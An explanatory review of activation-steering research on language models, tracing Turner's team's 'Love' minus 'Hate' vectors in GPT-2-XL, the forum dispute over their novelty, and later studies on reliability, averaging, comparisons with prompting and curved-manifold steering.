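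Kwa objected to the name "algebraic value editing" as "overly pretentious", because nobody knows what a model's values are. He thought the method's only connection to values was that it changes something whose influence depends on the context, which is far too broad a definition of a value. Turner replied that he had phased out the name for that reason and that only the code repository and the prediction markets still used it.

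The team changed the name more than its view. The May post still describes activation additions as a way to influence a model's "behaviors and values", and the team still suspected that the additions could change which goals a network pursues. The dispute over whether the maze edits changed a goal or a belief was about that suspicion.

In the comments, Turner was less confident. He thought the possibilities ranged from "superficial stylistic edits" to easy control of a model's priorities, and wrote, "I don't know what world we're in yet." When a reader suggested that language models might experience something like being drunk or angry, Turner thought the data didn't support such a strong inference. The reader agreed that the idea was speculation and gave it no more than a 50% chance.

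### Earlier ways of steering with vectors

The longest argument in the comments was about how novel the work was, which depends on what researchers had already done with similar vectors.

The best-known precedent is word2vec, a method that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. They trained simple networks to relate words to their contexts, and the resulting word vectors turned out to support arithmetic:

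king − man + woman ≈ queen

Similar differences connect countries with their capitals. This is the same idea as subtracting "Hate" from "Love", but the calculation only finds another word and doesn't alter what a larger network does while running.

Researchers used such differences to change the output of image models. In 2015, Larsen and colleagues edited faces by adding vectors inside a network that compresses images into short lists of numbers and reconstructs them. White's 2016 "smile vector" is the average list for smiling faces minus the average for non-smiling faces. Adding more of it widens the smile, and subtracting it reduces the smile.

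White also found a problem that applies to any contrast. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs, so the vector made faces look less masculine as well as happier. Balancing the two groups removed the unwanted effect. Turner took this as a sign that narrow steering is possible if the intended quality is the only consistent difference between the inputs. A single contrast pair, however, leaves nothing to balance or average, so every accidental difference between "Love" and "Hate", including the number of tokens, becomes part of the vector.

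Deep Feature Interpolation, also from 2016, made faces look older or added glasses by moving along straight lines in the activations of existing image networks that no one had trained for such edits. It was an earlier example of a result similar to the one the May post described as surprising, that GPT-2-XL tolerates vector arithmetic without any training for it.

Less earlier work dealt with language models, but some of it was very similar to these demonstrations. Subramani and colleagues (2022) kept the weights of GPT-2-small fixed and used numerical optimization to find a vector that made the model produce a chosen sentence. They could then change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting such vectors. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) changed what the six-billion-parameter GPT-J treated as true by adding an optimized vector to a single residual stream. Neel Nanda altered the predictions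 of a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, using directions found with linear probes.

The work that critics mentioned most often changes weights instead of activations. Ilharco and colleagues, in a paper from December 2022, finetuned a model on a task and subtracted its old weights from its new ones. The result is a task vector:

*τ* = *θ*(finetuned) − *θ*(original)

Adding *τ* to the original weights gives the model more of the trained behaviour, and subtracting it gives less. For example, they made a model produce less toxic text by training it on toxic text and subtracting the change. These methods differ in what they edit and in how they find the vector:

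| Work | What the edit changes | Source of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| White | Compressed form of an image | Averages over many labelled images |
| Subramani and colleagues | Activations of a language model | Optimization for each sentence |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Activations of a language model | Optimization |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Weights | Finetuning on a task |
| Turner's team | Activations of a language model | Usually two short texts, one run each |

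### The dispute over novelty

A commenter named Dan H asked for more thorough sections on related work, which in empirical papers usually cover ten or more publications. He had looked for a discussion of task vectors and eventually found one sentence in a footnote. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator whom the team had thanked for feedback, replied that he had counted about ten works in the section and its footnotes, and that a post could reasonably discuss others elsewhere.

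Part of this was a misunderstanding, because a formatting break had made the section appear to end after two papers. Dan H accepted the correction but said that most of the works after the break were much older, and that the one he considered most relevant still received only a sentence. Turner said he had moved some citations into footnotes so readers would reach the results sooner. He brought them back into the appendix, where he counted 14 papers, and added a paragraph on task vectors.

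Dan H's larger concern was how forum readers would judge the work. He had seen a good number of papers in the previous year that steered models with vector arithmetic. He worried that people who mainly read LessWrong and the Alignment Forum might be seeing the idea for the first time, and so overestimate the post's originality. He cited Kwa's praise as a possible example, and asked what it meant for the community if its members missed relevant progress published elsewhere.

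Habryka answered that the papers Dan H had co-authored discussed related work in about as much detail, often giving each item half a sentence. Dan H replied that the necessary depth depends on how similar the earlier work is. He wanted a conceptual comparison, and preferably an experimental one, when the main difference between two methods is that one changes weights and the other changes activations. Another participant compared a LessWrong post to a paper submitted for review, where reviewers normally point out omissions.

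A second critic wrote that the added paragraph hadn't helped, and at first assumed the method was basically the same as task vectors. Turner replied that the two were very different and offered a clearer wording, which said explicitly that his team's method doesn't change the weights. The critic then acknowledged that the post was more thorough than nearly everything else on the site, but argued that the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use, because three apparent differences from earlier work were minor: finding a direction by subtraction or by learning, editing activations or weights, and working with text or images.

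The claim about subtraction and learning is more than a loose analogy. The critic described simple averaging as roughly one step of gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks. Consider a linear probe *w* that should give a positive score to *h*(*A*) and a negative one to *h*(*B*). A standard measure of its error is

ln[1 + e^(−*w*·*h*(*A*))] + ln[1 + e^(*w*·*h*(*B*))]

If *w* starts at zero, one step of size *η* that reduces this error gives

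*w* = (*η*/2) × [*h*(*A*) − *h*(*B*)]

This is the steering vector, apart from its scale. But the equivalence applies to vectors from probes, such as Nanda's. Subramani and colleagues optimized the text that the model produces, which requires many steps through its later layers. The team said it cared about the difference partly because a subtraction uses no information about what those layers will do with the vector, so its success reveals more about how the model already represents things.

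Some changes to activations are equivalent to changes to weights. Turner later described the method as adding a bias to the model's computation. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output, and it is one of the model's weights, so adding the same vector at every token position would be identical to changing a bias. The GPT-2-XL edits add different vectors at a few chosen positions, which no change to a bias can reproduce.

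Another reader argued that the difference matters in practice. A task vector requires finetuning for many steps on a lot of data, whereas a steering vector requires very little text and no training. This reader considered the new method orders of magnitude more efficient. Dan H accepted that it was more efficient, but asked whether this came with worse performance. The reader agreed that a reviewer could reasonably ask for a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic text, and wanted to see one too.

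Turner had cited task vectors in March as complementary to his own method, and in the comments he mentioned an advantage they might have. If it is easier to train a model to be less honest than more honest, researchers could train it to be less honest and subtract the resulting weight change. He also acknowledged that researchers can combine finetuned edits just as they can combine steering vectors, so the exponential number of settings he had hoped for was not unique to activation addition. The team later changed the appendix to say that its approach "may have" advantages over finetuning, rather than that it "has" them.

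The critics were right that the broadest claims of novelty went too far. The May post's conclusion calls activation additions "a brand new way to interact with language models", although Subramani and colleagues had already steered a language model by adding vectors to its activations. The abstract of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* says "we introduce activation engineering", meaning changing activations at run time to control a model's output. The team's definition in May was broad enough to include switching off attention heads, which was not new either. The team introduced the name for this family of techniques and one technique within it. The paper's abstract credits Subramani and colleagues for the term "steering vector".

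The charge that the team hid earlier work is much weaker. Near the start of the post, the team wrote that it was not the first to steer language models by adding activation vectors, and claimed only to be the first to do so without finding the vectors through optimization. That difference is real, because a user could think of two phrases, subtract one's activations from the other's and see the effect within minutes, without labelled data or a training run.

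Even this claim needs qualifying, because the team itself cited parallel work. Merullo and colleagues (2023) took the vector that one layer adds when a model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", and added it in an unrelated context, where it turned "China" into "Beijing". That vector also came from an ordinary run of the model, without optimization. It carried out a specific step in recalling a fact, whereas Turner's team used contrasts between whole phrases to change the tone and subject of open-ended text.

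## Later tests on many prompts and models

Conmy rated a few dozen completions, and two people tried the French vector on two models. These tests were too small to show how often steering works. Later studies used hundreds or thousands of prompts, but most of them tested later variants of the 2023 procedure. These variants use vectors averaged over many texts, and researchers usually added them at other positions and in chat models, so the results are only indirect evidence about "Love" minus "Hate" in GPT-2-XL.

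### One contrast pair on larger samples

Turner's own team ran the tests closest to the original demonstrations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* uses the same method, adding the difference in activations from a single contrast pair at the front of the prompt.

The test of topic steering used GPT-2-XL again, with the " weddings" minus space vector and the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". It included 200 completions for each injection layer, with a coefficient of 1. At layer 6, the best layer, over 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. These percentages include every completion, so picking the best examples can't explain the result.

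The figure is surprisingly high compared with the May post's position test. With the same prompt, layer and coefficient, at most 70% of the completions in that test could have contained a wedding word. The earlier vector came from the singular " wedding" instead of the plural, and the completions may have differed in length. If the change from singular to plural explains most of the gap, users can't assume that similar wordings will work equally well.

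Steering had much less effect on other topics. The team built single-token vectors for a range of subjects and added them with a coefficient of 2 to the neutral prompt "Did you know that". GPT-3.5 judged whether each of 100 completions was on the chosen topic. Steering increased the share of on-topic completions by 5 to 20%, apparently in percentage points, for every topic except art. Much of the wedding result therefore seems to be due to a favourable prompt, since people go up to friends and talk about weddings.

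The team also ran a larger test of the claim that steering leaves other abilities intact, but again only for the wedding vector. They sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data, half of them containing wedding words. With the vector at layer 16, perplexity fell more in documents with more wedding words and hardly changed in unrelated ones. This removes the worry that the May result depended on GPT-4's prose or on one short summary about weddings.

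The team then averaged the change in each token's probability over 500 of the documents. " bride" became about five times as probable, and no token's probability fell by more than about 30% on average. Two tokens with no obvious link to weddings, "OG" and "08", also at least doubled in probability. The team conjectured that GPT-2-XL represents these tokens in directions that overlap with the wedding direction.

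The wedding vector barely changed how often the model's top guesses included the right word on ConceptNet, a set of nearly 30,000 fill-in questions about general knowledge, such as what a salad spinner removes. Neither test covers the stronger vectors used in the May demonstrations, and the team acknowledged not examining effects on reasoning.

### Toxicity and sentiment with "Love" minus "Hate"

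The team tested its best-known vector on two newer models from Meta, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 billion. To measure toxicity, they took random samples of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for testing how readily models produce offensive text, and scored the completions with Perspective, an automatic rater.

In the results below, disfluency is the perplexity of the completion according to a separate OpenAI model, so lower is better. Relevance measures how close the completion is in meaning to the prompt. PREADD-D is a rival method that compares a model's predictions with and without an extra prefix and adjusts each token's probability accordingly.

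| Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, steered | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| OPT, prompted | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| OPT, PREADD-D | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Llama-3, steered | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Steering lowered toxicity by about 16% in OPT and 5% in Llama-3. Both reductions were statistically significant but modest. Replacing OPT with an unsteered Llama-3 would have lowered toxicity almost as much as steering OPT did, and would have produced more fluent text.

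The comparison with prompting is weak because Turner's team reused the figures for prompting and PREADD from an earlier paper that used different methods. The earlier paper sampled from all possible next tokens, while Turner's team sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 30% of the probability. Sampling from more tokens makes any model's text stranger. The earlier paper also measured fluency with a different model. The gap between 54.3 and 13.8 therefore can't be attributed to steering, and the toxicity scores may not be comparable either. The comparison between steered and unsteered text from the same model doesn't have this problem.

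For sentiment, each model had to continue a film review from the IMDb website with the opposite sentiment, as judged by a trained classifier. The figures in brackets are disfluency:

| Model and method | Negative to positive | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 44.5% (9.4) | 17.5% (9.0) |
| OPT, steered | 56.4% (21.0) | 43.2% (24.2) |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 62.4% (67.1) | 63.1% (68.4) |
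| Llama-3, unsteered | 41.7% (6.1) | 13.8% (5.8) |
| Llama-3, steered | 66.9% (15.2) | 26.8% (8.6) |

Steering helped both models in both directions, which is good evidence that one pair of words can shift sentiment on average, but not that it can control sentiment reliably. Steered Llama-3 still failed to turn a positive review negative almost three times out of four. The unsteered models also changed negative reviews to positive over 40% of the time, so only the increase over the unsteered rate is due to the vector. For OPT, this increase is 12 percentage points, although the paper's appendix gives 21.

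Output quality fell more than it did for toxicity. Disfluency rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 3, and when Llama-3 turned negative reviews positive, relevance fell from 0.426 to 0.275. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable because a continuation that reverses the reviewer's opinion fits the review less well.

The paper's abstract claims the best results to date on both tasks. For sentiment, the claim is based on steered Llama-3's score of 66.9%, which the team compared with older methods running on older models. When both methods ran on OPT, PREADD-S changed the sentiment more often than activation addition in both directions, though its text was far less fluent by the paper's measure.

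### The May demonstrations on other models

The team also repeated five of the May demonstrations on Llama-1-13B, an earlier Meta model, using the same layers and coefficients. The love and praise vectors worked, but the other three, for anger, the Eiffel Tower and people getting hurt, failed. With the anger vector, the model told someone that they were "a very lucky person". Other settings might have worked better, because Llama-1-13B has a different number of layers and a wider residual stream.

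Even the successful love example is less impressive on Llama-1-13B, because the unsteered model already followed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love, in text presented as a song lyric. An equally hard search of unsteered outputs in 2023 might have found a similarly affectionate completion.

The wedding results transferred better to GPT-J-6B, where the vector again raised the probability of wedding words in particular. The effects of layer and coefficient also resembled those in GPT-2-XL.

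### Averaging over many examples

Averaging over many pairs should remove most of the accidental differences that a single pair leaves in its vector, while what the pairs have in common remains. With *n* independent pairs, the accidental part shrinks by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred pairs would leave about a tenth of it.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, replaced the contrast pair with two collections of text. They wrote each activation as

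*x* = *αf* + *b* + *v*

where *f* is the direction for the desired behaviour, *α* is its strength, *b* is the constant offset that Conmy had suspected in all activations, and *v* is everything specific to one text. Averaging over texts that show the behaviour makes *v* cancel out, leaving roughly *αf* + *b*. The average over ordinary text is roughly *b*. Mean-centring subtracts the second average from the first, which leaves the behaviour.

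Jorgensen and colleagues found the offset, which can be large, in a range of models. They averaged GPT-2-XL's activations at layer 29 over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and checked which tokens each average pointed to most strongly. The top five were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After mean-centring, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector to "victorious" and "triumph". Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" also removes the offset, so the 2023 method may have been a rough form of mean-centring.

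The researchers also compared the two methods directly by having GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments with either a "Love" minus "Hate" vector or a mean-centred vector made from loving texts that GPT-3.5 had written. After tuning, both vectors reduced toxicity, and the mean-centred one did better on toxicity and sentiment. This gives the 2023 contrast pair some independent support, although the researchers added their vectors at the last token instead of the front. They described the two methods as comparable on this task and thought mean-centring was mainly useful because it also works for targets with no obvious opposite, such as a genre.

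Contrastive activation addition keeps the pairs but uses many of them. Nina Rimsky and colleagues, including Turner, introduced it in December 2023 for the chat versions of Llama 2. They started from multiple-choice questions on which one answer shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other doesn't. For *N* questions, the vector is

*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*h*(question, answer with the behaviour) − *h*(question, answer without it)]

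They recorded both activations at the answer letter, "A" or "B". The two inputs are otherwise identical, so they line up, unlike the 2023 sentence pairs. If each letter represents the behaviour in half the pairs, the difference between the letters themselves averages out. The team added the vector at every position after the user's question, rather than only at the front of the prompt.

The key result was that vectors built only from multiple-choice answers also changed what the models wrote freely, according to ratings by another language model, Claude 2. This brought the work closer to the behaviours that had motivated it than the earlier examples of weddings and insults had. But the method also changed the texts, positions and models, so we can't tell from its success how much averaging contributed.

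### How often steering goes the wrong way

Steering can improve results on average while backfiring on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for such inputs by testing contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat and Alibaba's larger Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

For each question, the researchers took the model's raw score for the answer showing the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference with the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, meaning that adding more of the vector made the answer showing the behaviour less likely.

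*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the same method, tested on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat, moved the scores the wrong way for about a third of all samples. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

These figures count any movement in the wrong direction, however small, so the model may still have chosen the same answer. A rate of 50% is about what a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce, since it would push some samples up and others down at random. The vectors for the worst datasets therefore probably failed to capture the behaviour, rather than capturing its opposite. Even so, an operator who adds a vector to suppress a dangerous tendency needs it to work on the inputs where that tendency appears.

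Some of the failures come from a bias towards particular answer options. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often works better when the desired answer is "A" than when it is "B", or the reverse, depending on the dataset, and the same happens with "Yes" and "No". They had already balanced how often each letter was the desired answer when they built the vectors. Balancing removes the letters' average difference from the vector, but it can't make the model equally easy to push towards both. In some datasets, these biases account for much of the variation in the vector's effect between inputs.

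How well steering works also depends on the behaviour being steered. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that a vector averaged from the activation differences for individual questions steered better when those differences pointed in similar directions. The vectors also worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate clusters.

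Anyone with a set of pairs can therefore check how well the pairs agree before relying on the vector. The 2023 procedure does not allow this check because it uses only one pair.

More than one direction can work, even when the pairs within one set give similar directions. The same study's seven types of prompt produced vectors that performed about equally well, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. The search for perpendicular "write code" vectors had found a more extreme case of this.

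Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives. Vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, though less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They tended to transfer worse the more the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This correlation was weak, but it is unwelcome for safety work, which often aims to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

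These failure rates don't apply directly to the 2023 vectors. A vector made from a single pair of prompts should be noisier than one averaged over hundreds of pairs, but it may also be easier to steer a model toward weddings than toward a political attitude. The sentiment results on film reviews are also averages, and Turner's team did not report how many individual reviews became less positive when they added the vector.

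Steering also fails because models differ. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Two compress example word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, into a vector of activations. One adds the vector to the existing activations and the other overwrites them with it. (The paper calls the second kind "task vectors", but they are unrelated to the weight differences of Ilharco and colleagues.) The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of late and early layers to favour factual answers, without adding a vector.

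Many models showed no improvement, and some became worse. DoLa, for example, raised accuracy on one measure of truthfulness from 26% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, the model family its inventors had used, but lowered it from 44% to 39% in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2. These results are weak evidence about contrast pairs themselves, but they are a good reason not to generalise from one or two models. That caution also applies to the finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

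### Prompting and finetuning

The 2023 comparison with prompting used a single extra word, and the later one took its prompting scores from another experiment. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting more fairly. It used two instruction-tuned models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The models had to answer ordinary requests while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the response.

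A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*a*), relevance to the request (*b*) and fluency (*c*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any zero rating makes the score zero. A vector therefore scores zero if it makes the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer without addressing the request.

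Difference-in-means steering was the tested method most similar to the 2023 one. For each concept, Wu and colleagues averaged the activations for 72 examples with the concept, subtracted the average for 72 without it, and added the result during generation. They chose the steering strength on half of the test requests and measured performance on the other half. Prompting performed best, followed by finetuning. The only activation method competitive with them was one the researchers had designed themselves, which learns its vector by training.

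Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that steers with a subspace of several directions instead of a single difference vector. On AxBench it beat difference-in-means steering by 0.36 to 0.47 points, or 75 to 151%, which means difference-in-means scored between about 0.24 and 0.63 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 2. Prompting still did better than both methods.

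But the subspace method beat prompting in all three models tested on three other benchmarks, which covered truthfulness, personality traits and emotion. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* suggests that explicit instructions are particularly effective for controlling topics. That would make sense, because "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is easy to follow, while "be truthful" doesn't specify which claims are false. Much of the subspace method's AxBench score (0.14 to 0.19 points) came from tuning it separately for each concept, so it lacks some of the convenience that made the 2023 method attractive.

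A second revision concerns sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activations into many separate features. These had done badly on AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that they can come close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, if labelled examples guide the choice of features. This result doesn't change the ranking of prompting above finetuning. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) designs activation edits to mimic the effects of prompting.

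AxBench also has limits. According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), its concepts are often very fine-grained because they come from sparse-autoencoder features, and its requests were not designed to test particular concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only by measuring fluency and instruction-following. A method could damage a model's arithmetic, for instance, without lowering its score.

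The choice of models also favours prompting. Google trained these versions of Gemma to follow instructions, whereas GPT-2-XL only continues text and may not respond to a request to talk about weddings. Activation addition could therefore have had an advantage over prompting in GPT-2-XL. Writing an instruction is an easier and more effective way than activation addition to get a modern chat model to discuss a particular topic.

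### Straight lines and curved paths

All the vectors discussed so far move activations in a straight line. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on contrastive activation addition, Braun (2026) proposes that this is why they fail on some behaviours. If a model represents a behaviour in a way that no single direction approximates well, adding one fixed vector will help on some inputs and do harm on others. The scattered activation differences fit this explanation but don't prove it, because badly written question pairs would also produce scatter.

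Tan and colleagues note that a representation can be linear locally without being linear globally, just as a small part of a circle looks almost straight. Success on a few inputs therefore doesn't show that a concept has one direction everywhere. That claim needs tests across very different inputs.

*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example where the curve is visible. The researchers asked Llama-3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations formed seven clusters, one for each day, arranged roughly in a circle. The model's output probabilities formed a similar circle, and neighbouring days received more probability than distant ones.

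The researchers fitted a curve (a one-dimensional manifold) through the clusters and compared moving from Monday to Friday along it with moving in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's most likely answer went through the days in order. Along the straight line, the model gave probability to tokens that aren't days of the week.

Geometry explains the difference. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any of the days. An edit that goes halfway along this line produces activations that would rarely occur in normal use.

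A fixed vector has another problem on this circle. The vector that takes Monday exactly to Friday should mean "four days later", so adding it to Wednesday should give Sunday. Instead, it gives a point 2.2 from the centre, well outside the circle, and the nearest day is Thursday. The same edit works perfectly for one input but not another, as in the reliability studies. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and are less regular, but this problem doesn't depend on the exact spacing of the days.

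Goodfire reports similar structures for months, letters and ages, and for a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. All of these have a natural order, and the months, like the days, form a cycle. Love and hate may not lie on a comparable curve, and the experiment did not test any of the 2023 vectors. If such curves exist for sentiment or anger, they would matter more at the large coefficients used in 2023, because a straight line departs further from a curve the longer it gets.

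Following a curve also requires knowing its shape, so the researchers had to collect activations for every day of the week before fitting the path. Turner's team needed only two short texts to make a vector. A curved edit is therefore most practical for concepts whose intermediate values someone can list in advance.
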